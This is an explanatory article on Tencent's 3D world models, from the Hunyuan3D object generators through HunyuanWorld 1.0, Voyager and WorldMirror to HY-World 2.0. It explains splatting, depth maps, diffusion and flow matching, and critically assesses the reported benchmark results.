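# Tencent's 3D world models, from Hunyuan3D to HY-World 2.0

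## What a 3D world model produces and how it differs from generated video

HY-World 2.0 is an AI system that turns a line of text, one or more photographs, or a video into a three-dimensional scene. The Hunyuan team at Tencent, the Chinese internet and games company, released it in April 2026. It produces files that a game engine or a robot simulator can load, so a user can make a character walk through the scene, climb its stairs and bump into its walls. *HY-World 2.0* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the system's technical report, distinguishes world generation from world reconstruction. In world generation, the system has to invent most of a place from a sentence or a single picture. In world reconstruction, it recovers the shape of an existing place from many pictures or a video.

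Tencent calls HY-World 2.0 a world model, a loose term for a model that generates or predicts an environment in which someone can look around or act. Many world models produce only video, but HY-World 2.0 produces a 3D scene, which a computer stores differently from video.

### Triangles, points and soft blobs

A mesh is a surface made of connected triangles, the standard form for 3D objects in games and simulators. Graphics cards draw triangles very fast. Each triangle also has a definite position, so a physics program can calculate whether a falling ball is about to hit it and stop the ball there. Meshes work less well for hair, smoke or leaves, which have no simple surface to cover with triangles.

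A point cloud is a set of coloured points that sample the visible surfaces of a scene. Software can produce one with little extra computation when it works out where the camera stood for each of a set of photographs, because that process already involves finding the same details in several pictures and locating them in space. The points record the layout of a scene but make poor images, because gaps appear between them when a surface is viewed up close.

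In *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (2023), Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues replaced the points with semi-transparent blobs. Each blob is densest at its centre and fades outwards according to G(x) = exp(−½ xᵀΣ⁻¹x), where x is the offset from the centre and the matrix Σ sets the blob's size, stretch and tilt. The file stores each blob's position, shape, opacity and colour. The colour can vary with the viewing direction, so a polished table can change in appearance as the viewer moves.

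To draw the scene, the graphics card flattens each blob onto the image (this is the "splat"), sorts the blobs by distance and blends them from front to back. If c is a blob's colour and α its opacity at a given pixel, the pixel's final colour is

C = c₁α₁ + c₂α₂(1 − α₁) + c₃α₃(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) + …

If a red blob of opacity 0.6 sits in front of a blue one of opacity 0.5, red supplies 60 per cent of the colour, blue supplies half of the remaining 40 per cent, and whatever lies behind them supplies the last 20 per cent.

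Because this formula is smooth, a program can calculate how a small change to any blob would alter the picture, and use this to fit a scene to photographs. The blobs start out as a sparse point cloud. The program draws the scene from the position of each photograph, measures how the drawing differs from the photograph, and adjusts every blob's position, shape, opacity and colour to reduce the difference. It also adds blobs as it goes and occasionally removes some. Kerbl and colleagues' scenes ended up with one to five million blobs each, and a graphics card could draw them in full high definition at least 30 times a second.

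The procedure does not create solid surfaces. A splat wall is a cloud of translucent colour that looks like plaster, and a ball dropped on a splat floor falls through it. HY-World 2.0 therefore supplies splats for display and a coarser mesh, computed from the splats, that serves as an invisible floor and walls for collisions.

### From a flat picture to a place in space

When HY-World 2.0 is given only text or one picture, it first makes a panorama, an image that covers 360° around and 180° from top to bottom, as seen from one point. The panorama is stored as a flat rectangle, like a world map, so things near the top and bottom look stretched and the left edge continues at the right. It shows only what is visible from that point, so it leaves out the far side of a parked car, for example. To show that side, the system needs a view from another camera pose, which is the camera's position and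 direction in the scene.

A depth map connects such views to 3D space. It gives, for each pixel, the distance from the camera to the surface seen there. For the pixel in column u and row v with depth D, the surface point is

P = D · K⁻¹(u, v, 1)ᵀ

where K describes the lens (its focal length and the centre of the image). P is a location relative to the camera, and the camera pose converts it into a location in the scene. Repeat this for every pixel and the picture becomes a point cloud. Clouds from overlapping pictures should coincide, but they do so only if the depths and poses agree. When a network estimates the depth of each picture separately, Guo and colleagues observed, the estimates contradict one another and one wall can turn into several thin layers.

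The surface normal, the direction a surface faces at a given point, is less fragile because an error in scale doesn't change it. A wall faces the same way whether it is two metres away or four. A program can also derive normals from a depth map by comparing neighbouring pixels. This is a useful check on the depths, because small errors in the depths of a tabletop make its normals point in different directions.

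A generative model has to fill in the unseen parts of a scene. HY-World 2.0 uses a diffusion model, which generates images, video or shapes by removing noise step by step. During training, a program adds random noise to real examples and the network learns to remove it. To make something new, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over many passes, guided by text or a picture. Different starting noise gives a different result for the same prompt, so if a model generates two views of one room separately, they may well show different things on the wall. Each pass also runs the whole network. Step distillation reduces the computation by training a fast model to reproduce in a few steps what the slower one does in many. The fast version of the view generator in HY-World 2.0 needs four steps.

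These passes usually work on a compressed version of the picture. An encoder turns the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent space, the diffusion model works on that grid, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. In HY-World 2.0's view generator, the grid has one cell for every 8-by-8 block of pixels, so a picture 800 pixels wide becomes 100 cells wide. This greatly reduces computation but loses some fine detail. Video models usually compress along time as well, with several frames sharing a cell. Guo and colleagues found that with this compression, fast camera movement causes blur and distorted shapes, which matters a lot when the next step is to measure geometry from those frames.

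### Leaving a room and coming back

Tencent has worked on both offline and online world models. An offline 3D world model, such as HY-World 2.0 or World Labs' commercial product Marble, builds a scene once, and ordinary graphics software then displays it. An online video world model, such as Google DeepMind's Genie, generates new video as the user moves or acts, without storing a 3D scene.

Suppose a player stands in a room with a red armchair, walks out into the corridor and returns a few minutes later.

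In an offline scene, the armchair is a cluster of splats in a file, which doesn't change when the player leaves the room. When the player comes back, the game engine draws the same splats again from the new camera pose. HY-World 2.0 does the heavy computation beforehand, taking 712 seconds (about twelve minutes) to build one scene on Nvidia H20 data-centre chips. Each redraw after that takes little computation, no matter how many people visit or how often.

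But the scene is static. A fire in the grate doesn't flicker, and the armchair stays where it is unless a developer programs a character to move it. Every additional room takes up storage. Mistakes also persist, so if the system never generated a view from behind the armchair, there will be a hole or a smear there on every visit. When Guo and colleagues built scenes from the panorama alone, without extra views, the results had large voids.

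An online model stores earlier frames, or a compressed record of them, rather than the armchair itself. It uses these and the player's latest key press to compute the next frames, quickly enough that the player does not notice a wait. Once the player is in the corridor, the chair no longer appears in the newest frames. Whether it is still there, and still red, when the player returns depends on how far back the record reaches and how well the model uses it. Willison (2024), in *Genie 2*, described Oasis, a Minecraft imitation by the companies Decart and Etched, in which a glance straight up at the sky or down at the ground was enough to make the model replace the player's surroundings with a different world.

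The newest systems last longer. Genie 4, the October 2026 version, can keep a scene coherent for two minutes, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, citing The Verge, in *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026). That would not cover the player's few minutes in the corridor. Google acknowledges that objects can drift over longer sessions, according to Popular AI's *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (2026). The newsletter fairly cautions that such lapses show the model is unreliable but do not prove that it has no internal representation of space. The unreliability is still a problem for a game designer, because a locked door has to stay locked. A conventional engine keeps a record that the door is locked. A splat scene contains no such record either, but it gives the developer a fixed door to attach one to.

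The online model also keeps using compute for as long as people play, and it has to run separately for each player unless players share a view.

A model that has learned from video, however, can show water, cloth and crowds in motion without anyone writing the physics or animating the figures. 虎嗅网 mentions maple seeds spinning to the ground and people moving about in a packed train. In Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, a user can type in a change of weather or a new character and watch it happen. To get the same from an offline scene, a developer would have to model, animate and place each thing by hand. The video model may be the better tool for a film-maker trying out a shot, or for anyone who wants two minutes of a busy street.

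3D world models and video generators differ more in what they produce than in how they work. HY-World 2.0 uses a video diffusion model to generate the views from which it builds its scene. Those views need to be consistent with one another only until the reconstruction is complete, after which the stored scene determines what the space looks like.

### Renderers, simulators and planners

"World model" covers more than these two. The Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *世界模型到底是什么* (2026), ranks it among the terms the AI field agreed on least in 2026, since people apply it to video generators, interactive environments, systems that predict abstract future states, and programs that drive robots. Teams that seem to be competing therefore report results that are hard to compare, such as image quality for one and a robot arm's success rate for another.

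On 3 June 2026, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her company, World Labs, proposed a way to classify world models. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* starts from a loop used in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error. An agent acts, and the action changes the state of the world, meaning every object with its position, speed and properties. The agent then receives a partial observation of that state, such as a camera image, and acts again. The taxonomy classifies models by which part of this loop they output.

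Renderers output observations as pixels for people to view, and visual quality matters most. World Labs put Genie 3 in this group because it still returns a picture, even though it responds to the player. Simulators output state, meaning geometry and physical structure that other programs can compute with. Planners take an observation and a goal and output an action, such as a robot's next movement.

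The essay's author has a stake in the argument, since the essay describes simulators as the most consequential of the three and presents Marble as the company's first step in that direction. There are also rival schemes. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, wants models to predict abstract representations of the world rather than pixels. Zhu Jun of Tsinghua University has proposed five levels, the first three of which are generating a world, interacting with it and acting in it. The three-part division has caught on nonetheless, and the Chinese science newspaper 科技日报, in *世界模型* (2026), was still using it in December. It is also easy to apply, since it requires only a look at the output.

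By that test HY-World 2.0 is a simulator, as Marble is, because it produces splats together with a mesh that a physics engine can use. World Labs ask for a representation that is faithful in its geometry, physics or dynamics, and HY-World 2.0 is a limited simulator because it addresses only the geometry. Its files describe shape and colour, but not weight, friction or hinges. It computes the mesh from depth images of the whole scene, and Guo and colleagues describe no step that would separate a cup from the table under it. A simulated ball will come to rest on that table, but a simulated robot cannot pick up the cup until someone has separated it from the table and given it a mass. The geometry also needs checking, because World Labs warn that generated shapes can look correct but pass through themselves or have the wrong scale, which makes any physics calculated on them meaningless.

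## Tencent's models for single 3D objects, 2024 to 2025

Before building models for scenes, Tencent built the Hunyuan3D series, which turns a picture or a sentence into a coloured 3D mesh of a single object, such as a chair or a cartoon penguin. Tencent published the weights of the first models in November 2024, version 2.0 on 21 January 2025 and version 2.1 on 13 June 2025. It has offered later versions mainly through a website and a cloud service.

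The first version, *Hunyuan3D 1.0* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), builds a 3D object in two steps. A diffusion model generates six images of the object, spaced 60 degrees apart around it and level with its middle. A second network then predicts a mesh from these images in one pass, a method called feed-forward reconstruction. Hunyuan3D 1.0 comes in two sizes. The smaller takes about 10 seconds per object and the larger about 25, plus about 15 seconds to colour the surface. Yang and colleagues relied on an image model because 3D examples are scarce. The largest public collection held about 10 million objects, far fewer than the images available for training.

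On a sample of scanned household objects, the larger model had an average surface error of 0.175, compared with 0.214 for the best competitor, OpenLRM. But the six drawings are never fully consistent with one another, and none shows the object from above. The model gave a head of garlic a flat top until Yang and colleagues also fed the user's original picture to the second network.

### How version 2.0 compresses a shape

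Version 2.0 generates the shape directly in 3D, then paints it. Since the two stages are separate, a user can also use the second stage to paint a mesh that an artist made by hand. The technical report, *Hunyuan3D 2.0* (Zhao, Lai and colleagues, 2025), describes both stages.

A diffusion model needs examples in a uniform format, but one mesh may have a few hundred triangles and another a million. Zhao and colleagues therefore first trained an autoencoder, whose encoder converts each shape to a latent code and whose decoder converts the code back to a shape.

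To encode a mesh, a program scatters points over its surface and records each point's position and surface normal. It spreads some points evenly and concentrates others along edges and corners, because with evenly spread points alone, the autoencoder usually lost the details of complex objects. The program then picks a smaller set of well-separated points by repeatedly taking the one farthest from those already picked. Each picked point becomes a token, which is a short list of numbers. The encoder fills the tokens with information from all the scattered points using attention, which computes a weighted mix of many inputs. The code for one object has at most 3,072 tokens.

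A shape token has no fixed position, unlike a cell in an image's latent grid, so it has to encode both where its piece of the surface is and what that piece looks like.

For any point in space, the decoder predicts the signed distance to the object's surface. The size of the number gives the distance, and the sign shows whether the point is inside or outside the object. A program evaluates this at every corner of a regular 3D grid. Marching cubes, an algorithm from 1987, then converts the values into a triangle mesh, cell by cell. If one corner has the value +0.3 and the next has −0.1, the surface must cross the edge between them, about three quarters of the way from the first to the second. The algorithm joins these crossing points to form the triangles.

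In training, the autoencoder minimises

L = E[(D(x | Z) − SDF(x))²] + γ·L_KL

where Z is the code, D(x | Z) the predicted distance at a random point x, and SDF(x) the true one. The second term, weighted by γ, keeps the codes compact and the space between them continuous, which makes it easier for a diffusion model to generate new ones. In a reconstruction test, the restored shapes overlapped the originals by 93.6 per cent of their combined volume. The best earlier autoencoder in the comparison, Direct3D, reached 88.4 per cent with three times as many tokens.

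### From a picture to a mesh

The model that generates the code is a diffusion transformer, a diffusion model built from attention layers. Before it runs, a program cuts the object out of the user's picture, scales it to a standard size, centres it and places it on a white background. An image encoder turns the result into tokens, and the transformer processes these together with the shape tokens.

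Zhao and colleagues trained it with flow matching, a form of diffusion that connects noise and data by straight lines. Take a code x₁ from the training set and random noise x₀ of the same size. A point on the line between them is

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁, with t running from 0 to 1,

and the velocity along the line is x₁ − x₀. The network receives x_t, t and the picture c, and learns to predict that velocity by minimising

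E‖u(x_t, c, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖².

To make a new object, the program starts at a random point, computes the velocity there, takes a small step in that direction and repeats. If one number in the code starts at −1 and the network predicts a constant velocity of 4, ten steps of length 0.1 bring it to 3. In practice the predicted velocity changes along the way, because the same starting noise could lead to many different shapes. The decoder then turns the finished code into a mesh.

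Generating a shape takes 6 gigabytes of graphics memory, and shape and texture together take 16, so a good gaming computer can run the whole system. In March 2025 Tencent added faster, step-distilled versions, a smaller shape model, and a model that accepts several pictures of the same object.

### Painting the mesh from several sides

The mesh has no colours at this point. A photograph of the object supplies them only for the side it shows, and they include shadows and highlights. If these were copied onto the mesh, they would stay there even when a game lit the object differently, so an image model first removes the lighting from the photograph.

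Next, a program chooses 8 to 12 viewpoints around the mesh. It starts with four at right angles and then keeps adding the one that shows the largest area not yet covered. A diffusion model based on Stable Diffusion 2, an open image generator, paints the object from each of these. It receives renderings of the mesh that show surface normals and 3D positions, so that the paint follows the shape. Within the network, three attention operations run side by side:

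Z = Z_self + λ_ref·A_ref + λ_mv·A_mv

Z_self relates the parts of one view to each other, A_ref adds information from the user's picture, and A_mv adds information from the other views, which keeps a stripe on the front of a jacket from changing colour on the side.

Another model sharpens the views, and a program projects them onto a texture map, a flat image that wraps around the mesh. The program fills patches that appear in none of the views, such as the inside of a fold, with a weighted average of nearby colours.

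### How much better was it?

Zhao and colleagues compared renderings of finished objects from five systems. CMMD and the two FID scores measure how much the renderings differ from the reference images, so lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well the renderings match the input, so higher is better.

| System | CMMD | FID (CLIP) | FID (Inception) | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan3D 2.0 | 3.193 | 49.165 | 282.429 | 0.809 |
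| Commercial model 3 | 3.218 | 51.574 | 295.691 | 0.799 |
| Commercial model 2 | 3.368 | 49.744 | 294.628 | 0.806 |
| Trellis (open) | 3.591 | 54.639 | 289.287 | 0.787 |
| Commercial model 1 | 3.600 | 55.866 | 305.922 | 0.779 |

Hunyuan3D 2.0 has the best score in every column, but its lead over the runner-up is only 0.4 to 2.4 per cent, and Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error. They also don't name the commercial products, so nobody outside Tencent can repeat the test. The lead over Trellis, the open competitor, is clearer. For bare shapes, two unnamed products each beat Hunyuan3D 2.0 on one of the four measures. One matched the text descriptions better, and the other matched the input pictures slightly better.

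Fifty volunteers also judged 300 results that Tencent had not hand-picked. They preferred Hunyuan3D 2.0 overall, most clearly for how closely it followed the input picture.

### Version 2.1: materials and training code

Version 2.0 paints only colour, so gold looks like yellow paint. Version 2.1 generates the maps that game engines use for physically based rendering (PBR), which calculates how each material reflects light. *Hunyuan3D 2.1* (2025) describes a painter that produces an albedo map, which holds the surface's colour without light or shadow, and maps of how metallic and how rough each spot is. With these maps, a game can show a helmet gleaming as a torch passes while its leather strap stays dull.

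Materials are hard to infer from one photograph because a bright spot may be white paint or a reflection. The training therefore uses pairs of pictures that show the same object under different lighting, and penalises the model when it infers different materials from the two. The painter generates albedo and metal-roughness maps in two parallel branches. The metal-roughness branch reuses the albedo branch's matching between photograph and object, so that details such as the edge of a metal buckle fall in the same place in both maps. In a texture test, the distance from reference images (FID with CLIP features) fell from 26.44 for 2.0 to 24.78. This score measures resemblance between images and does not directly test whether the material maps are correct.

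Tencent also released the code for preparing data and training the models, whereas for 2.0 it had released the weights and the code to run them. This let other developers retrain the system on their own objects. The shape model was trained on more than 100,000 objects and the painter on more than 70,000. Training the painter took about 180 GPU-days, or a little over three weeks on eight chips. The release does not include everything needed to reproduce the same model, because part of the shape data came from custom collections that *Hunyuan3D 2.1* does not list among the released items. Tencent's community licence also limits how people may use the Hunyuan3D weights.

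### Later versions and the commercial service

Ten days after 2.1, Tencent published a report on version 2.5 but did not make the model available for download. *Hunyuan3D 2.5* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a new shape model with up to 10 billion parameters, compared with 3 billion in 2.1, that produces sharper detail, including the right number of fingers on a hand. In a user study, participants preferred its results in 72 per cent of image-to-3D cases. On three of the four automatic shape measures, however, 2.5 scored lower than the smaller 2.1 had in its own report, even though both reports give the same scores for older competing models. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that these measures "could not fully reflect the model capabilities". Either the measures miss fine detail, which is plausible because they sample only a few thousand points from each surface, or the larger model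 improved the shapes less than the report's pictures suggest. The user study supports the first explanation, although Tencent ran that study itself.

On 26 November 2025, Tencent (2025) worldwide launched its commercial service, which by then included version 3.0. Early that year, its web studio had required a login through WeChat, QQ or a Chinese phone number, according to the AI news site The Decoder. The new service gave each user 20 free generations a day and let companies connect their own software. Tencent reported more than 3 million downloads of its open 3D models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face since November 2024. It also reported more than 150 corporate customers in mainland China, including the game-engine company Unity China and the 3D-printer maker Bambu Lab. *CoLa3D* (2026), a research paper on splitting 3D objects into parts, could cite only the service's web address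 for version 3.1.

On 26 March 2026, Tencent Cloud (2026) announced a partnership with CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models with over 12 million users. CGTrader planned to build Tencent's generator into a tool that turns its customers' pictures into 3D objects. By 27 November, downloads of the series had passed 6.53 million, according to *腾讯混元发布 Hy3D 3.6* (2026) on the news portal 中华网. These are the company's own figures, and a download count is a poor measure of how many people use a model, since one developer may download the same files many times.

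In August 2026, Tencent used the shape model from the open 2.1 as the starting point for *Hunyuan3D-Buffalo 1.0* (2026), which can also answer questions about an object, edit it from written instructions and generate a part that the user names. The newest commercial model, Hy3D 3.6, came out on 27 November 2026. It compresses shape and texture into one shared code instead of painting a finished mesh, according to TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy3D 3.6 for professional 3D asset generation* (2026). Tencent offers it through its website, a programming interface and its own creative tools.

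### Why an object generator cannot make a place

All of these models are designed to exclude an object's surroundings. Yang and colleagues removed complex scenes from the training data of version 1.0. Version 2.0 removes the background from the input image, so it keeps only the kettle from a photograph of a kettle on a stove.

They also discard size. Every object in the training data for 2.1 is scaled to fit the same cube, so a thimble and a cathedral come out equally large. A developer who wants both in one scene has to supply their sizes and positions, because each mesh is centred in its own space. Generating twenty pieces of furniture one after another doesn't determine how to arrange them in a room.

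Enlarging the cube to hold a street would not help much, because the cells would grow with it. On a grid with 256 cells per side, a one-metre chair gets cells of about 4 millimetres, but a 100-metre street gets cells of about 40 centimetres, too coarse to capture a doorstep. Lai and colleagues do show a large scene with a recognisable bowl in it, but the result is closer to a diorama, which looks right from outside. These models' training pictures also come from cameras around the object, pointing inwards, whereas a player looks out from inside a place.

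Hidden surfaces are also harder to generate for a scene than for a single object. 中华网's *腾讯WorkRally首批接入混元Hy3D 3.6，一张设定图生成近200万面3D高模* (2026) describes how Hy3D 3.6 generated the far side of an antique cannon's barrel and carriage from one drawing. A cannon is nearly symmetrical, so the visible half is a good guide to the rest. A photograph of a room taken with a 60-degree field of view covers a sixth of the horizon and gives little indication of what is behind the photographer. Tencent could reuse its object models for individual items in a scene, but it needed another way to generate the space around them.

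## The first scene models: HunyuanWorld 1.0, Voyager and WorldMirror, July to October 2025

In the second half of 2025, Tencent released three models for whole scenes. HunyuanWorld 1.0, which Tencent later called HY-World 1.0, turns a sentence or a picture into a scene around a central viewpoint. HunyuanWorld-Voyager generates further views of a scene along a camera path. WorldMirror calculates 3D geometry from a set of pictures.

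### From a panorama to separate layers

Tencent published HunyuanWorld 1.0 on 26 July 2025, according to its code repository. Because 3D scenes to train on are scarce, the system uses an image diffusion model to produce a panorama and then converts it to 3D (Wang, Wang and colleagues, *HunyuanWorld 1.0* technical report, 2025).

If the user supplies text, a language model translates Chinese prompts and adds detail, because users' prompts differ in style from the captions in the training data. A photograph needs more preparation, since it has to go in the right place on the panorama at the right size. Take a pixel on the horizon, x columns to the right of the photograph's centre. If the lens has a focal length f, measured in pixels, that pixel lies in the direction

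θ = arctan(x/f)

and belongs in column W·(½ + θ/360°) of a panorama W pixels wide. Once the program has placed the photograph, the diffusion model fills in everything around it.

Few photographs come with a reliable focal length, so a separate network estimates it from the picture, and an error in the estimate distorts the panorama. A photograph 1,000 pixels wide with f = 500 spans 90 degrees, a quarter of the panorama's width. If the network estimates 866 instead, the program squeezes the same picture into 60 degrees, and the diffusion model then extends a room whose proportions are already wrong. *HY-World 2.0*, by Guo and colleagues, describes this as a weakness of the first version, because camera parameters are often missing or inaccurate, which restricted the pictures the system could handle and often led to visible distortion. The panorama model in version 2.0 has no projection step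 and learns the placement from examples.

The diffusion model also receives a text prompt with the photograph. If the prompt only describes a photograph of a statue, more statues may appear around the square. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, therefore lists the prominent objects so that the diffusion model avoids repeating them. It then describes the full surroundings, from foreground to background. Panoramas also often have a visible seam where their left and right edges meet. To prevent this, the program extends each edge with material from the opposite one while the diffusion model removes noise, and blends the overlap.

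At this point the scene is still one flat picture. Artists usually build a scene from a sky dome, a terrain and separate objects, and Wang and colleagues divided theirs the same way. The vision-language model lists the objects that a player might want to interact with and sorts them into layers, for example nearby cars in one and distant buildings in another. A detector draws a box around each object, and a second network traces its outline. The program then cuts out the front layer, and a version of the panorama model fills in what might lie behind it. The program repeats these steps until only the background and the sky remain. Wang and colleagues trained this version of the model on pairs of panoramas that show the same place with and without an object.

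Each layer also needs a depth map. A network estimates one for the original panorama, which provides the depths of the front objects. The network then estimates the depths of each uncovered layer separately, and the program adjusts the new estimate to match the first wherever both show the same surface. Suppose the first map puts the visible part of a wall at 4 metres, and the map made after a sofa is removed puts the same part at 5 metres. Multiplying the second map by 0.8 corrects the depth of both the visible wall and the patch that the sofa had covered. Without this adjustment, the newly painted wall could appear in front of the sofa. The sky gets a constant depth slightly beyond the farthest object.

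To make a mesh, the program lays a regular grid of triangles over each layer and moves each corner to its depth. A car made this way has only the side that faces the centre of the scene. The system can instead pass the cut-out car to Hunyuan3D, which generates a complete car. A placement program puts it back into the scene, supplying the size and position that the object models discard. A developer can then move, turn or resize the car without disturbing the street. HY-World 2.0 has no equivalent step, so the older system is more useful to game developers in this respect.

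The meshes are large, so Wang and colleagues compress them by 80 per cent for game engines and 90 per cent for web pages. The system can also produce splats.

### How good were the scenes?

Wang and colleagues compared renderings of finished scenes with those from four other systems. BRISQUE and NIQE estimate visual defects from pixel statistics, so lower scores are better. Higher scores are better for Q-Align, a quality rating by a vision-language model, and for CLIP. CLIP scores for pictures and for text are on different scales.

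| Input | System | BRISQUE | NIQE | Q-Align | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | HunyuanWorld 1.0 | 36.2 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 84.5 |
| Picture | DimensionX | 45.2 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 83.3 |
| Picture | WonderJourney | 51.8 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 81.5 |
| Text | HunyuanWorld 1.0 | 34.6 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 24.0 |
| Text | LayerPano3D | 35.3 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 22.0 |
| Text | Director3D | 49.8 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 23.5 |

HunyuanWorld 1.0 has the best score in every column, although LayerPano3D, which also builds layered scenes from a panorama, comes close on BRISQUE. HunyuanWorld's panoramas have a clearer lead, scoring 4.4 on Q-Align when generated from text and 4.3 when generated from a picture, compared with 3.7 and 2.7 for the best competitors.

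None of these scores measures geometry. Wang and colleagues list only turning angles for the test camera in HunyuanWorld 1.0's scenes, up to 90 degrees in the picture test and a full 360 degrees in the text test. A scene built from a panorama looks best when the viewer turns on the spot, so the table is little help to a game developer who needs to know how the scene looks when a player walks through it. The Decoder's *Tencent releases "Hunyuan World Model 1.0-Lite"* (2025) described the scenes as interactive 360-degree panoramas with restricted movement. The Lite version, released in August 2025, needs less than 17 gigabytes of graphics memory, about 35 per cent less than the original.

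### Why one panorama leaves holes

Imagine standing at the centre of a room and facing a cabinet 1 metre wide. The cabinet is 2 metres away, and the wall behind it is 4 metres away. From there, the cabinet covers a stretch of wall 2 metres wide. A step of 1 metre to the right brings half of that stretch into view. In general, a sideways step of length b uncovers a strip of width

w = b·(Z/z − 1)

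where z is the distance to the object and Z the distance to the surface behind it, until the whole covered stretch is in view. The original panorama has no pixels for this strip.

In a point cloud, the strip is empty. *PanoDreamer* (2025), a paper on a similar panorama method, describes such holes around the edges of objects as soon as the camera moves. In a mesh made from a single sheet, triangles stretch from the cabinet's edge to the wall and smear their colours across the gap. *WorldExpand* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a later method from Tencent and Beijing Jiaotong University, gives this stretching as a reason to avoid such meshes.

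The layers in HunyuanWorld 1.0 solve the easiest part of the problem. The system has already painted a wall behind the cabinet, so the strip shows plausible wallpaper. But the side of the cabinet is missing unless Hunyuan3D generates the entire cabinet. An open doorway is harder because there may be a whole room beyond it, with furniture that hides other furniture. Yin and colleagues count HunyuanWorld 1.0 among the methods that remain tied to one centre even when they complete hidden layers.

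Walking towards a surface also enlarges its pixels. In a panorama 4,000 pixels wide, one pixel covers about 1.6 centimetres of a wall 10 metres away. That is sharp enough from the centre, but the same pixel looks ten times larger to a viewer standing one metre from the wall.

*SphericalDreamer* (2026) describes panorama scenes as usable only in a small area around the centre, and extends that area by fusing several panoramas. Yin and colleagues also extend it, by generating four more panoramas from new positions. Tencent first addressed the limit in 2025 by generating video.

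### Voyager: colour and depth along a path

HunyuanWorld-Voyager takes one picture and the user's chosen camera path, and generates a video that follows the path. Unlike an ordinary video model, it also generates a depth map for every frame. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (*Voyager*, 2025) built it on Tencent's video generator, HunyuanVideo. Tencent released the weights in September 2025.

Suppose the picture shows a corner shop and the camera path leads round the corner. A network estimates the picture's depth map, and a program converts it into a point cloud, then draws the cloud from each pose on the path. These drawings show the shop front from new angles, with blanks where the cloud has no points. The diffusion model then completes the drawings.

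Drawings in colour alone can mislead the model. When the camera comes close, gaps open between the points of the shop front, and points from the building behind it show through. The colours don't show whether such a patch is a distant wall or a poster on the near one. A depth map drawn from the same points distinguishes the two, because the distant wall has larger values. Voyager therefore receives both drawings, and it generates colour and depth together. A program stacks each colour frame above its depth map in one tall picture, with a blank row between them, so attention can relate any part of one to any part of the other. Small extra modules feed the incomplete drawings into every layer of the network, because the generated frames drifted away from the drawings when the model received them only at the start of the network.

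Training with depth as well as colour led to much higher scores on WorldScore, a benchmark for generated worlds. The 3D consistency score was 68.86 with colour alone, 78.58 with depth added, and 81.56 with the extra modules as well. Camera control, which measures how closely the video follows the requested path, rose from 74.98 to 85.04 and then to 85.95.

Every new frame has a depth map, so the program can convert the frame into points and add them to the cloud, which Huang and colleagues call a world cache. When the path leads back to the shop, the program draws the shop from the stored points, however long ago it was last in view.

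Storing every pixel of every frame would soon fill the cache with millions of points. The program adds a point only where the existing cloud leaves a gap in the current view, or where the existing points belong to a surface facing away from the camera, such as the front of a signboard seen from behind. This cuts storage by almost 40 per cent with comparable visual results.

Voyager generates 49 frames at a time, or about two seconds of video, according to TechSpot. For longer videos, consecutive clips overlap by half. The program starts each overlap from the previous clip's frames, averages the two clips' versions of it, then adds a little noise and has the model remove it. This smooths the jumps in colour between clips.

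To train the model, Huang and colleagues collected more than 100,000 clips. Most came from RealEstate, a collection of videos that mainly show home interiors. About 18,000 came from DL3DV, another collection of real-world videos, and the team rendered over 10,000 more from 1,500 scenes in the Unreal game engine. The real videos had no depth maps or reliable camera poses, so the team estimated these with existing networks and converted all depths to a common scale.

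### What Voyager's tests measured

In the main video test, Huang and colleagues took 150 RealEstate clips that Voyager had not trained on. They gave each model the first frame and the camera path, and compared the generated frames with the real ones. One of their measures was PSNR, in decibels:

PSNR = 10·log₁₀(1/MSE)

where MSE is the average squared difference between the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Voyager reached 18.75 and the best competitor, FlexWorld, 18.28. In terms of typical pixel error, that is roughly 11.5 per cent of the brightness range compared with 12.2. Both scores are low partly because the test has only one right answer. A model that invents a convincing sofa where the real flat had a bookcase loses points.

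Huang and colleagues then built splat scenes from the videos. When VGGT, a widely used reconstruction network, supplied the camera poses and starting points, Voyager's and FlexWorld's scenes scored nearly the same, at 17.74 and 17.62. Voyager's score rose to 18.04 with its own depth maps. The generated depth was therefore more useful than a separate estimate made afterwards, at least for indoor scenes like those that dominated the training data.

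WorldScore is a broader test, with 2,000 starting pictures that include outdoor and stylised scenes. Voyager had the highest average, 77.62, ahead of the 3D method WonderWorld at 72.69. But WonderWorld did better on camera control (92.98 against 85.95) and 3D consistency (86.87 against 81.56), the two qualities that matter most for building a scene. Huang and colleagues note that Voyager's camera travelled farther than those of other methods, which makes consistency harder to maintain. That may explain part of the gap, though they did not compare the methods over equal distances.

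Tencent says Voyager needs at least 60 gigabytes of graphics memory for a picture 540 pixels high, according to The Decoder's *Tencent's Voyager can simulate camera motion in 3D scenes without traditional modeling*. TechSpot reported that errors build up over long paths and are worst when the camera turns through a full circle. Panoramas handle full turns best, so the two models complement each other. Wang and colleagues therefore present Voyager as an extension of HunyuanWorld 1.0, with the finished panorama scene supplying the first points in Voyager's cache.

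Slashdot's *New AI Model Turns Photos Into Explorable 3D Worlds, With Caveats* quoted the technology site Ars Technica as saying that the results "aren't true 3D models". That is a fair description of the video. A program can compute a point cloud directly from the depth maps, but a game would still need surfaces.

### WorldMirror: geometry in one pass

WorldMirror came out in October 2025 as version 1.1 of Tencent's world model. According to TechNode's *Tencent's WorldMirror 1.1 3D generation model enables single-GPU real-time deployment* (2025), the company said it lets users generate 3D worlds in seconds on a single graphics chip. "Reconstruct" is more accurate than "generate", because WorldMirror reproduces only what its input pictures show. For example, it will not produce a back garden from photographs of the front of a house.

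Traditional reconstruction software refines its estimates of shape and camera poses over many rounds. *WorldMirror* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2025) estimates them in one feed-forward pass, as VGGT does, and starts from VGGT's trained weights. Unlike VGGT, it can use extra measurements if the user has them, and it predicts more kinds of output.

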